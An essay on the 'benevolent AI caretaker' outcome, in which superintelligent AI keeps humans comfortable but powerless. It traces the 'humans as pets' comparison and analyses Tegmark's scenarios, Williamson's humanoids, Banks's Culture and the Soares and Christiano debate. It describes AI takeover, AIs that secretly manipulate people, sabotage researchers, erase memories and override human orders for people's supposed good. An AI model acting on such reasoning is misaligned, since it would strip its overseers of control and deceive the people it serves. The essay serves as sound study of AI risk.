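# Humans as pets: the benevolent AI caretaker outcome and the case for calling it least bad

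## What the caretaker outcome is and where the comparison with pets comes from

The caretaker outcome is a scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) holds decisive power and keeps humans alive and comfortable, but humans do not control their collective future. Writers on AI often explain it by comparing humans with pets. The best-known version of the comparison comes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who said in 1970 of future computers: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

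Some people who study AI risk now take that thought almost literally. They argue that if humans lose control to machines far more capable than themselves, a comfortable life without power is the best result anyone can realistically hope for. This is a comparative judgement, and critics dispute it for different reasons. Some think humans can keep control, some doubt that such an AI would keep humans at all, and some regard being kept as a catastrophe in itself.

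### Minsky's remark

The journalist Brad Darrach reported the remark in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. He also interviewed Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers he met expected governments to hand computers more and more of the economy, military planning and even diplomacy, because computers would do the work faster and more cheaply. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert thought that people had to solve the problem of control before that happened. Otherwise, a computer in charge of the economy or nuclear defences might put its own efficiency above its ethical obligations, and so destroy the social order or humanity itself.

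Minsky said that humans might never get control back from the computers, that they would survive "at their sufferance", and that with luck the computers might keep them as pets. Becoming pets is therefore a lucky outcome of a disaster. When Darrach suggested unplugging the machine, Minsky answered that switching off a system that runs a country's economy is like cutting off the country's food supply, and that it would leave the United States at the mercy of the Soviet Union, which he placed about three years behind in AI.

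Minsky clearly did not welcome this. He told Darrach that he had repeatedly warned the Pentagon about "very dangerous country". But he wasn't much attached to human supremacy either. When Darrach asked whether evolution in circuitry had replaced evolution in protoplasm, Minsky smiled and said, "And why not?" Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory whom Darrach visited hoping for reassurance, went further and said that if humans and machines ever came into conflict, he would be loyal to intelligent life in whatever medium it arose.

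The quotation may not be accurate, because Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. According to historians of the field, he was objecting to a forecast in the same article that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would arrive in "from three to eight years" and reach genius level a few months later. His complaint does not single out the sentence about pets, but Darrach took down both statements and was careless elsewhere. He called Alan Turing "Ronald", wrote that Shakey rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, and thought that with the right equipment it could explore the moon for months on its own.

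*Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) describes a more limited machine. It operated in half a dozen rooms containing large painted blocks, and Edward Feigenbaum guessed that it travelled less than a kilometre in total. Peter Hart, who helped build it, wrote that Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate a bit". The pets line fits the rest of what Minsky told Darrach about control, so it may well be close to what he said, but relying on its exact wording would be unwise. Its influence doesn't depend on that wording. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, for example, used the line as the starting point for an argument that even a kind AI would leave humans unfree.

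### Before and after Minsky

The comparison is more than a century older than Minsky's version of it. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, made it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the newspaper The Press of 13 June 1863. Butler applied the new theory of evolution to machinery and wrote that once machines had overtaken humans, humans would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". The letter, as printed in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*, adds that man would continue to exist, would even improve, and would probably be "better off in his state of domestication under the beneficent rule of the machines" than in his present wild state.

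Butler based this on how people treat animals. He argued that we are kind to our horses, dogs, cattle and sheep, and give them whatever experience shows to be best for them. But people eat cattle and sheep, and an owner's kindness to livestock lasts as long as it serves the owner's purposes. So even in Butler's examples, "domesticated" covers a much wider range of fates than "pet" does.

Butler did not recommend this prospect. His letter ends with a call to destroy every machine, and he added that if people found this impossible, it would prove that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". IFLScience quotes those words alongside the cheerful ones, which on their own make him sound like an advocate.

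Butler's second treatment, in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), leaves less doubt. He gave the argument to a writer in an imaginary country who wants to abolish machines. This writer says people must either suffer a great deal now by giving up machines or sink gradually until they rank with the beasts of the field. He complains that many seem willing to accept "so dishonourable a future" because they think humans would still exist and would probably be better off. Butler had turned his own sentence from 1863 into the excuse of people who give in. The later debate follows the same outline, with one side appealing to human welfare and the other to human status.

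Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory (the mathematical study of communication), returned to the comparison with dogs in an interview for the magazine Omni, *Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987). The quotation collection *Claude Elwood Shannon* includes the exchange. The interviewer asked whether robots would ever be complex enough to be friends of people. Shannon thought so. He saw no limit to what machines could do, and he sounds untroubled when he says he can imagine a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans".

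A popular version of the remark adds that Shannon was "rooting for the machines". He may have said those words elsewhere, but they are not part of this exchange, which moves straight on to whether a robot could become president. Readers have had trouble deciding what he felt. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* takes the dog to stand for companionship and loyalty, but its headline presents the remark as a warning. Shannon did believe the gap would open soon. In Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, he called it plausible that machines would be "beyond humans" within a few decades.

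Technology executives took up the comparison in the 2010s. In 2015 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, asked whether humans would end up as gods, pets or ants. Some months later he spoke happily of being a family pet whom the machines would look after. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, disliked the idea. He said humans would be like house cats next to a much more intelligent AI, and gave this as a reason to connect human brains to computers.

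The comparison with pets has served as a warning (Minsky, Musk), as a satire on people who would settle for such a life (Butler), and as a fairly agreeable prospect (Shannon, and Wozniak in his later comments). None of them gave much reason to think machines would want pets. Butler came closest, with an analogy to human habits.

### The basic terms

In discussions of AI risk, *superintelligence* means an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. *Alignment* means making an AI's aims match what its developers, or people generally, want. An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems gain effectively all power against their developers' intentions. A takeover could lead to the caretaker outcome, but people could also bring it about by giving up control gradually or deciding to hand it over.

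*Agency* is the ability to make choices that affect one's own life and the shared future. A dog chooses where to lie down and which stick to chase, but has no say in whether the family moves house. Humans under a caretaker might similarly have a great deal of choice in their own lives but no say in the shared future.

A *suffering risk*, or s-risk, is the risk of a future that contains suffering on an astronomical scale. People who call the caretaker outcome the least bad are usually comparing it with such a future as well as with extinction. But the caretaker outcome could itself involve suffering on that scale, because it guarantees comfort only to humans, and the AI could in principle permit or cause enormous suffering in other beings.

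An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Permanent disempowerment* means that humans survive but lose control over their future, with no realistic way to regain it.

### Why survival is not enough

Under this definition, a catastrophe can leave everybody alive, because the definition is based on the loss of potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom already defined the category this broadly in 2002. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides it into three endpoints: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. The paper describes the state of the world using separate quantities for biological survival, the capacity of civilisation, and meaningful human agency. A caretaker outcome could do very well on survival and capacity while leaving humans almost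 no agency.

High marks on survival and capacity can't make up for that, because of how the endpoints combine. If $E_{\text{bio}}$, $E_{\text{civ}}$ and $E_{\text{agency}}$ stand for the three endpoints, an existential catastrophe $E$ is their union:

$$E = E_{\text{bio}} \cup E_{\text{civ}} \cup E_{\text{agency}}$$

To avoid $E$, humanity has to avoid all three endpoints. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the separate chances to get the overall one, since the endpoints may share causes. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding each. Multiplication gives about a 73% chance of avoiding all three, but the true figure could be anywhere from 70% (if no two ever occur together) to 90% (if all three always occur together).

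They make a second division that matters more for the caretaker outcome. Let $C$ be a civilisation-scale disaster caused by AI, and $C^c$ its absence. Then

$$P(E) = P(E \cap C) + P(E \cap C^c)$$

The last term covers futures in which humanity loses its potential without any such disaster. If people delegate so much that they become comfortably and permanently dependent, and daily life is never disrupted, the outcome falls entirely under this term. Anyone who estimates existential risk by counting only disasters assumes the term is zero, usually without arguing for it.

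Sienicki and Sienicki do not count dependence, temporary delegation or a limited interruption of control as permanent disempowerment. To avoid permanent disempowerment, humans need the practical ability, through their institutions, to change the AI's objectives, challenge its decisions and revise the arrangements under which it works. They need not supervise its every action or understand every part of the systems they rely on. They could lose this ability while their institutions kept operating, for example if a parliament went on passing laws after its votes had stopped making any difference.

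Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to separate humans' present influence from their future influence. $H_{\text{agency}}$ is a rough scale from 0 to 1 for how much influence humans have at a given time. $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is the probability that they keep or regain their influence, given some hazardous process. If an AI governs for thirty years under an arrangement that reliably returns power to humans afterwards, $H_{\text{agency}}$ is close to zero during those years but $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is high, and the arrangement is a regency. If there is no realistic route back to power, the same daily life is permanent disempowerment. A low $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is only a forecast, so anyone who claims the loss is already permanent has to show why no route remains.

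An AI that could return power to humans and might do so, but cannot be made to, is hard to place in either category. If a "realistic mechanism" has to be something people can operate themselves, this is already permanent disempowerment. If a good chance that the AI will change course is enough, the classification depends on evidence about the AI's character, which may be very hard to get.

One could also deny that permanent disempowerment is a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that classifying it as one depends partly on value judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Somebody who cares only about how well lives go could question whether billions of healthy, contented people had lost any potential, and much of the dispute over "least bad" starts with that question.

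### Five questions for every version

The word "pet" covers animals as different as a sheepdog that roams a farm, a neutered cat in a flat and a bulldog that struggles to breathe because of how people bred it. Proposals and stories about AI caretakers vary at least as much, and five questions help to tell them apart.

1. **Who holds power?** It might be a single superintelligence, several AIs that check one another, or a few humans who command the AI and keep everyone else. Minsky's remark answers this question and none of the others.
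2. **How many people live?** A caretaker could look after the whole population or keep a few thousand specimens, and "humans survive" would be true either way. Owners decide how many pets there are.
3. **Does the AI alter them?** Butler expected humans to "improve" under the machines, and domestication did turn wolves into dogs. An AI might change bodies, or it might change desires so that people stop wanting what they can't have.
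4. **Do they know their situation?** A dog has no idea that anyone owns it. If humans didn't know who governed them, their contentment would tell us little about whether they accepted the arrangement.
5. **Can they refuse or leave?** One person may be free to turn down the AI's care and live elsewhere, while humanity as a whole has no way to end the AI's rule. It is worth asking about both.

The answers also affect one another. For example, an AI that reshapes what people want can let anyone leave its care, because nobody will want to.

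## Imagined caretakers: Tegmark's scenarios, the Culture and With Folded Hands

Minsky and Butler said almost nothing about the pet's daily life. The fullest account comes from Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. His book *Life 3.0* (2017) sketches twelve ways the world might look in the ten thousand years after people succeed or fail in building superintelligence.

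In most of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, no AI rules over living humans. People confine the AI, ban it, forget how to build it, or die out. In one, many AIs own most of the world and leave humans alone out of respect for property rights, though Tegmark doubts that machines that don't need humans would respect human property for long. In the other four, a single AI holds decisive power and humans live on under it. Tegmark wrote these thought experiments to make readers decide what they want, so they aren't evidence of how likely a caretaker is. They do show how different the lives of humans who are "alive and comfortable" could be.

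### Four ruling AIs

Of Tegmark's scenarios, the zookeeper is the closest to Minsky's remark. An all-powerful AI keeps some humans for roughly the reason that people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. They are an entertaining curiosity, and keeping them takes almost none of its resources. It gives them food, safety and enough stimulation to make them interesting to watch. Tegmark expects their lives to be less fulfilling than they could be, because people design zoos to please the visitors rather than the pandas. He lists no rules, and the AI would hardly need any. The humans know their status and sometimes lament it. The only advantage he gives is that some humans remain, which matters to anyone who would find a world without people sad even if wonderful machines had inherited it.

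He also describes a second, more troubling route to the zoo, in which developers try to build a friendly AI and give it the goal of keeping at least a billion humans safe and happy. The AI could meet that goal by confining them in a "happiness factory" with virtual reality and recreational drugs. It could then devote the rest of the Earth and the cosmic endowment (all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use) to other projects. Nobody in this version wanted a zoo, and the developers came close to making the AI care about people as they had intended.

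The benevolent dictator is an AI whose goal is human flourishing. Its developers avoided defining happiness as whatever people report, since an AI could maximize that score with a morphine drip. Instead, the AI works out what utopia would look like for creatures with the preferences evolution gave us, then builds it. It ends poverty and disease and divides the Earth into sectors for different tastes, including learning, art, parties, wilderness, old-fashioned farming and many religions, and people can move between them.

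In every sector, people may not harm one another, make weapons or try to build a rival superintelligence, and the AI controls the size of the population. Each sector can add its own rules, and anyone who breaks one must choose between the punishment and permanent banishment from the sector. Tegmark imagines two women who fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. They can go to jail, or they can leave and never see their friends again unless the friends leave too. Everybody has a bracelet or an implant through which the AI can watch, punish, sedate or kill them.

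Everyone knows the AI is in charge, and most people think this is good. I would not put much weight on that approval, even inside the story. Tegmark adds that people who want more say over their society keep quiet because they know that challenging the AI would be suicidal, so an opinion poll would count them as satisfied when they are afraid.

His other main complaint about the dictatorship is that life there may feel pointless. People have no reason to do science when the AI already has the answers, or to invent anything when the AI will supply it on request. He borrows a character from Julian Barnes's novel *A History of the World in 10½ Chapters*, who spends aeons in a heaven where he gets whatever he wants and finally asks to be annihilated. This may overstate the problem, since people still play chess decades after a computer beat the world champion. But many scientists want to find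 out what nobody knows, and solving a puzzle with a known answer may not satisfy them.

The protector god also wants people to be happy, but it considers feeling in control of one's own life a large part of happiness. So it hides well enough that many people doubt it exists, and it mostly lets them make their own decisions. Tegmark suggests that in the 1930s it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It could also prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that looked like luck, or give someone an idea for a useful invention while they slept. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed a similar "Nanny AI" that works in the open.

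Tegmark expects many people to like this future because it resembles what monotheists already believe or hope for. But people would suffer from preventable disasters that the AI must allow in order to stay hidden, much as the British codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game* act on only a fraction of the submarine attacks they know about. The AI also has to hold back most of its technology, since people can use only what they could plausibly have invented themselves. It protects only the *feeling* of control. Someone who cares about how life feels from the inside might rank this scenario first of the four, but for someone who thinks agency matters in itself, the main thing it adds to the dictator scenario is people's false belief that they are in control.

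The gatekeeper's only aim is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. Tegmark credits the idea to his colleague Anthony Aguirre. The AI would begin gently, by spreading the view that human self-determination is good and superintelligence is best avoided. If researchers carried on anyway, it would discourage them, then distract them, then sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their progress from their computers and memories.

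The gatekeeper leaves everything else to humans, so people who value self-government would find much to like in this scenario. They would also be safe from any worse superintelligence. Critics could object that technology would never be allowed to reach superintelligence, which might confine humanity to the Solar System if settling space requires it. The gatekeeper is hardly a caretaker, because it would not intervene if people inflicted great suffering on one another or died out. Yet humans could never change its aim or overrule it. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's strict test, that alone makes it permanent disempowerment, even though people would govern nearly everything that governments deal with now. The test seems too coarse for ranking outcomes, because it puts the gatekeeper and the zookeeper in the same class.

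The table sets out how the four compare on the five questions from the previous section.

| | Who holds power? | How many people live? | Does the AI alter them? | Do they know? | Can they refuse or leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zookeeper** | One all-powerful AI | Perhaps only a breeding population; a billion or more in the second version | Drugs and virtual reality in the second version | Yes | No |
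| **Benevolent dictator** | One AI, openly | A large population, which the AI limits | It repairs bodies and fits trackers, but works with the desires people already have | Yes | They can change sector but can't leave its rule |
| **Protector god** | One AI, in secret | Tegmark sets no limit | It plants ideas and may erase knowledge of its existence | Mostly not | No, since they can't refuse what they don't know about |
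| **Gatekeeper** | One AI on a single issue, humans on the rest | As many as humans manage to keep alive | It may erase researchers' memories | Perhaps at the start, but its sabotage is almost invisible | They can ignore it unless they try to build a rival |

In all four, humanity as a whole cannot end the arrangement. They differ in how the AI treats individuals and how much it tells them.

### What readers said they wanted

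Tegmark tried the scenarios on his friends and colleagues and found "no consensus whatsoever". People who liked one scenario usually disliked something about it too. The Future of Life Institute then surveyed the public online to accompany the book. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) charts the first 14,866 responses. Participants said whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should be in control if it arrived, whether an AI helper should be conscious, and which of the twelve scenarios they preferred.

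The respondents were self-selected, since anyone who came across the survey could take it, and readers of a book about superintelligence are not representative of the public. The size of the sample therefore doesn't help show what people in general want.

The wording may also have influenced respondents' choices. Those who had not read the book could rely on a cheat sheet, *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), which describes each future in a sentence or two. Its descriptions of the dictator and zookeeper scenarios include the inhabitants' verdicts. Most people under the dictator view the strict rules as a good thing, while the humans kept by the zookeeper lament their fate.

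Even with a perfect sample, the survey would not have tested the claim that a caretaker is the least bad outcome, because its question was about people's ideal society. The claim is about what to hope for once humans have lost control. A person could rank the zookeeper scenario eleventh out of twelve and still agree with Minsky that humans would be lucky to get it.

A later national poll in the United States avoids the problem of volunteer respondents, though it did not ask about caretakers. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll alongside a call to prohibit superintelligence, reported that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development.

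### Robots that guard people from harm

Tegmark's dictator works because its developers defined human flourishing correctly. The American science-fiction writer Jack Williamson imagined what might follow from a slightly wrong definition in *With Folded Hands* (Williamson, 1947). In the story, a guilt-stricken inventor builds robots called humanoids to end war. One central machine controls them all, and they have a single Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm".

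The humanoids are gentle, impartial and impossible to resist. They spread from planet to planet and take over every task. According to the Kirkus review of *The Humanoids*, they also forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new.

The humanoids' well-meant directive contains three commands but no rule for resolving conflicts between them. If someone orders a humanoid to go away and let him climb a ladder, obeying him exposes him to harm. Isaac Asimov's better-known laws of robotics explicitly rank a human's safety above a human's orders. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay comparing the two writers, argues that both sets of robots follow essentially the same rules. In practice, Williamson's humanoids adopt the same ranking, so they disregard any order that would be risky to follow.

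Nearly everything people do is a little risky. The directive has no threshold below which a danger can be ignored, and it doesn't count what people gain by taking a risk. If only preventing harm matters, the best life is one in which people do nothing but sit with folded hands.

The humanoids also regard unhappiness as harm. When people find the protection unbearable, the robots operate on their brains to remove the wish to rebel and any memory of having rebelled. At the end of the story, the main character insists that he is perfectly happy, because he has seen what happens to people who aren't. Tegmark's dictator goes less far and frightens its critics into silence, but in neither world could an outside observer learn anything from people saying they are content.

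Williamson wrote the story in the aftermath of Hiroshima. The encyclopaedia entry *With Folded Hands* quotes his worry that well-intentioned technologies might have disastrous long-run consequences. He later continued the story in a novel, *The Humanoids*, which Kirkus Reviews found more hopeful. Developers now train AI systems on enormous numbers of examples instead of giving them one sentence to obey, so this exact failure is unlikely. But a trained system can also end up pursuing most of what people value and missing a part of it, and the story's lesson is that the missing part might be the one that made the rest worth having. Its humanoids meet much of the definition of a caretaker, since everyone survives and nobody goes hungry.

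### The Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks also imagined machines that want people to be well, in a long series of novels set in a civilisation called the Culture. He called it a "secular heaven" and his "personal Utopia", according to *The Endless Lives of Iain M. Banks* (2013). The Culture has some thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy, with no money, no laws and no need to work. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run its starships and many of its artificial worlds.

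Banks himself made the comparison with pets in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994), an essay that Ken MacLeod posted to an internet newsgroup at his request in August 1994. Banks explains that starships don't need people to run them, and that the people on board have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

That line is about starships, but most of the Culture's people live on Orbitals, vast rings that circle a star, so it applies less broadly than it seems to when quoted alone. It also covers drones, which are independent AIs of about human intelligence, so the gap in status is between the Minds and everyone else, biological or machine.

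Away from the ships, Banks gives ordinary citizens more power than any of Tegmark's four rulers except the gatekeeper would allow. Anyone can call a vote on any issue at any time, and every human or machine the result would affect has one vote. A supervising AI usually carries out the decision, and the humans involved act more as liaison officers than as executives. There is less scope for voting on a starship, though Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

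Nothing is compulsory in the Culture, and people enforce good manners by not inviting offenders to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again. Tegmark's dictator, by contrast, puts its bracelet on everyone.

Nearly all of the Culture's people carry engineered genes, can switch off pain, and have glands that release drugs into the blood on command. They can also change sex at will, over about a year. Banks gives these powers a political use. If one sex had a better life, more and more people would switch to it, and the imbalance would show everyone that something was unfair. If most people chose to spend their lives drugged, that would show that reality needed improvement. The Culture is supposed to respond to these signs of discontent, while Williamson's humanoids treat discontent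 as a medical condition of the person who has it. This seems to me the deepest difference between the two fictions, deeper than how much everyday freedom each allows.

### Are the Culture's people pets?

Banks admits that wealth can't satisfy one of his people's needs, which is not to feel useless. Part of his solution is that machines could do all the work but leave some supervision to others, and the amount can be adjusted to match demand. An unkind reader might compare this to a good zoo hiding food so that the animals have something to look for. The people also take second-hand pride in Contact, the branch of the Culture that meets other civilisations and sometimes interferes in them for their own good.

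Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who helped found the study of AI risk, pressed this point in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008). He compares the Culture to C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children supposedly defeat the White Witch, but the lion Aslan does the real work and could have managed without them. He argues that the Minds play Aslan's part in the Culture. They become the main characters, and everyone else has little effect on what happens.

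Yudkowsky objects to the Minds because they overshadow people, not because they mistreat them, though he doesn't use the word "pets". He rejects the defence that the Minds merely need better rules against manipulating people, since perfectly behaved Minds would overshadow everyone just as much. He asks readers whether they wouldn't prefer to have the same health, wealth, freedom and long life with no Minds around. A critic may protest that without the Minds there would be no such wealth. Yudkowsky replies that this concedes his point, because it makes the Minds a drawback that people accept in exchange for the wealth.

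He also rejects Contact's good works as a justification for the humans' existence, because Minds could do them better and faster. Nor does he think rescuing others can give life a lasting purpose, since one day there may be nobody left to rescue. In his view, either the Culture's way of life is good enough to be an end in itself or it needs to change. He would change it by letting people slowly grow into Minds, or by keeping superintelligences out of the places where ordinary people live. Failing that, designers could give any new human-level minds a different emotional make-up, so that being outclassed would not bother them.

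One reader of the essay objected that humans do need the Minds, because human societies have always fallen to people who wanted power for themselves, and something has to stop them. This is a serious argument for a guardian, but it comes closer to justifying a gatekeeper than a ruler who does everything. Another reader doubted that gradual growth would solve anything, because someone would always want to become a Mind at once, and everyone else would again be overshadowed by a superior being.

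A third appealed to Adam Smith and the economics of trade. Even if one country makes everything more efficiently than another, both gain when each specialises, so perhaps the Minds would always have a use for humans. A further reply gave a counterexample. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. Together they can produce 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. But if somebody uses the human's share of matter and energy to build a second Mind, the two Minds can produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. Gains from trade give a country a reason to deal with neighbours who already exist, but they don't give a Mind a reason to keep spending resources on humans that it could put to better use. The Minds look after people because they like them or because of how their designers made them, and hardly at all because people are useful.

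In his essay "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that humans could be anything more than pets in a world run by superintelligent AIs, however friendly the AIs are. Fortune (2023) describes the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. ForkLog reports that Buterin considers it extremely unstable for such machines to take orders from ordinary humans, as they do in much science fiction. Like Williamson, he worries about AIs taught to protect people, because he sees no clear way to make sure that the lesson holds in situations their developers didn't foresee. He wants people to grow, as Yudkowsky did, and would rather they kept up with the machines. CryptoSlate's *Buterin sees benefit of 'uploading' minds and need for open-source innovation* lists copying human minds into computers among the routes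 he favours.

A defender of the Culture can answer that its people, unlike pets, can vote and can leave the Culture altogether. Those who stay may spend their lives on a cruise ship, in a hollowed-out asteroid or asleep for a thousand years. Groups can leave as well as individuals, which no group under Tegmark's dictator could do. Before the Culture's long war with a people called the Idirans, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to take part. Those that voted against declared themselves neutral, and many of their inhabitants stayed outside the Culture after the war ended.

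Variety alone doesn't settle the question, because the dictator's sectors also provide plenty of it. The right to leave matters more, but it has limits. People who leave lose access to the Culture's technology, and Contact supervises their arrival elsewhere so that they don't start with too great an advantage over the locals. Contact can also intervene later. If a would-be emperor takes his own starship to a backward planet, Contact will follow him there. These conditions seem reasonable, and a democracy might impose similar ones. But the Minds are powerful enough to withdraw the right whenever they like. Sparrow's objection, discussed in a later section, centers on whether people are free when they depend on a ruler's good nature. The right to leave also doesn't show that people born into the Culture ever agreed to live in it.

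The defence also depends on people having somewhere else to go. Banks's galaxy contains a few dozen major space-faring civilisations and hundreds of minor ones, so people can leave the Culture for another society. After an AI takeover on Earth, there would probably be no such place unless the AI set one aside. People who used their right to leave would then be moving to a reserve protected by the same AI they wanted to escape.

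Banks could decide that his Minds would be kind. In his account, other AIs design them, within broad limits, to want to live, to be curious and to enjoy existence. He thought it quite possible that such beings would agree to help the civilisation that made them. If nobody had managed to design a superintelligence this way, people would need some other reason to expect it to let them live.

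## An AI that spares humanity because doing so costs little

A superintelligence might spare humanity because doing so would take so few of its resources. It could eventually reach billions of galaxies, and eight billion people on one planet need almost nothing by comparison. This hope appeals to people who doubt that anyone can design a kind AI, because it seems to require no kindness. Those who have argued about it in most detail agree that the AI would need some kindness, but they disagree about how much, and about how likely an AI is to have it.

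### Why an indifferent AI would kill

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies AI risk, argues against this hope in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He gives several reasons why an AI that neither likes nor dislikes humans would kill them, any one of which would be enough.

Living things store energy, and an AI could burn them as fuel. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hasn't rechecked in years, that a square metre of the biosphere holds about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight delivers in a day. That isn't much, but an early boost would let the AI send out probes sooner and reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. The Sun's far larger supply of energy wouldn't spare the biosphere, because the AI can use both. If the AI doesn't care about humans, it will harvest the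 biosphere whenever doing so yields more energy than it uses.

The AI could also kill everyone indirectly. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere, the Earth would freeze.

People who have just built one superintelligence might build another, and the second could threaten the first. Soares thinks it would be easier for the first to take humans apart than to watch all of them indefinitely while they tried to evade it.

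People sometimes take comfort from the fact that humans haven't killed all the cows. Soares replies that nobody can yet turn a cow's matter into something more useful than a cow, and that cultured meat may change this. Horse numbers fell dramatically once there were cars. The remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. He accepts that humans could survive in the same way, but only if the AI enjoyed having humans around more than anything else it could make from their atoms. He doesn't think anyone knows how to build such an AI.

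### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an American alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Soares had not quantified how much an AI would gain by killing everyone.

Christiano thinks sparing humans would mainly slow an AI down. Industry that grew as fast as possible would ruin the climate and kill people as a by-product, which he finds more plausible than people dying because an AI built a Dyson sphere. An AI that kept the Earth habitable would have to grow a little more slowly, and he guesses that this would delay it by something like a month. That delay would barely reduce the resources it eventually controls, and the energy in the biosphere is tiny compared with those resources.

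Christiano thinks a powerful AI could deal with the risk of a rival using just as few resources. Even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend less than a trillionth of its resources to make it extremely unlikely that humans would ever seriously inconvenience it. Carl Shulman, another researcher, agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment and added that several superintelligent guards for every human would not take many resources compared with keeping the human alive.

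Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people collectively spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping strangers, treating fictional characters well and honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. The AI's gain would be so small that even a very faint wish for humans to live would outweigh it, and an equally faint wish for them to die would also be decisive. The outcome therefore depends on whether the AI cares at all, and in which direction. Christiano complained that Soares had hardly discussed this.

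He still put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%. He thinks the most likely cause is conflict between AIs, because a lead of a few days can win one of them a much larger share of the resources, even though it adds almost nothing to the total. A weak AI might kill people to win control or to keep it. An AI might also be impatient, or want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. He thinks an AI could also kill people out of indifference, but that this is less likely than any of the other causes.

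### How hard is it to make an AI care slightly?

Soares replied that his post was only about AIs that don't care at all. But he had already said that instilling slight care is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". In his view, the hard part is getting an AI to care about the right thing, and to keep caring about it after it has become vastly more capable and has thought its values through. Requiring only a trillionth of the usual amount of care would therefore make the problem only slightly easier.

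In a later exchange he said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. An AI with a slight fondness for humans might similarly use its trillionth on something it liked better than the humans who already existed. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something "kinda like humans", but he counts it as death if the AI replaces people with an optimised imitation.

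Christiano answered that ordinary kindness includes trying something else if the creatures you are trying to help hate what you are doing. Humans who wanted to be kind to a weaker species that could talk would ask it what it wanted, and would soon learn that it didn't want to be murdered. He also pointed out that humans, the only highly intelligent species observed so far, spend more than a millionth of their resources on the interests of weaker creatures. Anyone confident that AIs will care a million times less needs a good explanation for the difference.

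One example is weak evidence, and training a language model is very unlike evolution. But weak evidence is a reason to doubt both sides' conclusions, and Christiano has the stronger argument on this narrow point. Soares shifted his view slightly, saying the exchange had made him take more seriously the possibility that an AI would keep and warp existing humans instead of killing them.

Shulman objected that telling people death is almost certain would be misleading if survival is fairly likely, because most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. He compared it to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everybody. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, and doubted that people would put themselves and their families first if they reflected on it. He also said that he was not arguing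 with high confidence against a small human future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He had not thought much about which was likelier, because he considered all such futures trivial compared with the loss of the cosmic endowment.

### A few parts in ten billion of the Sun's light

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), attacked a cruder form of the hope, which is that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. His argument starts with a sum. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with its own radius $r$, about 6,400 kilometres. By the time the Sun's light has travelled the distance $d$ to the Earth, about 150 million kilometres, it has spread over a sphere of that radius. The Earth's share is therefore

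$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{r^2}{4d^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI with a Dyson sphere would have to give up that fraction of its income to leave a gap for the Earth.

Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77 of his $170 billion, which is the same proportion. Arnault will not send you the money, because he could spend it on something he wants and his wealth gives him no reason to want your happiness in particular. Even if he gave away his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after a little over two billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that.

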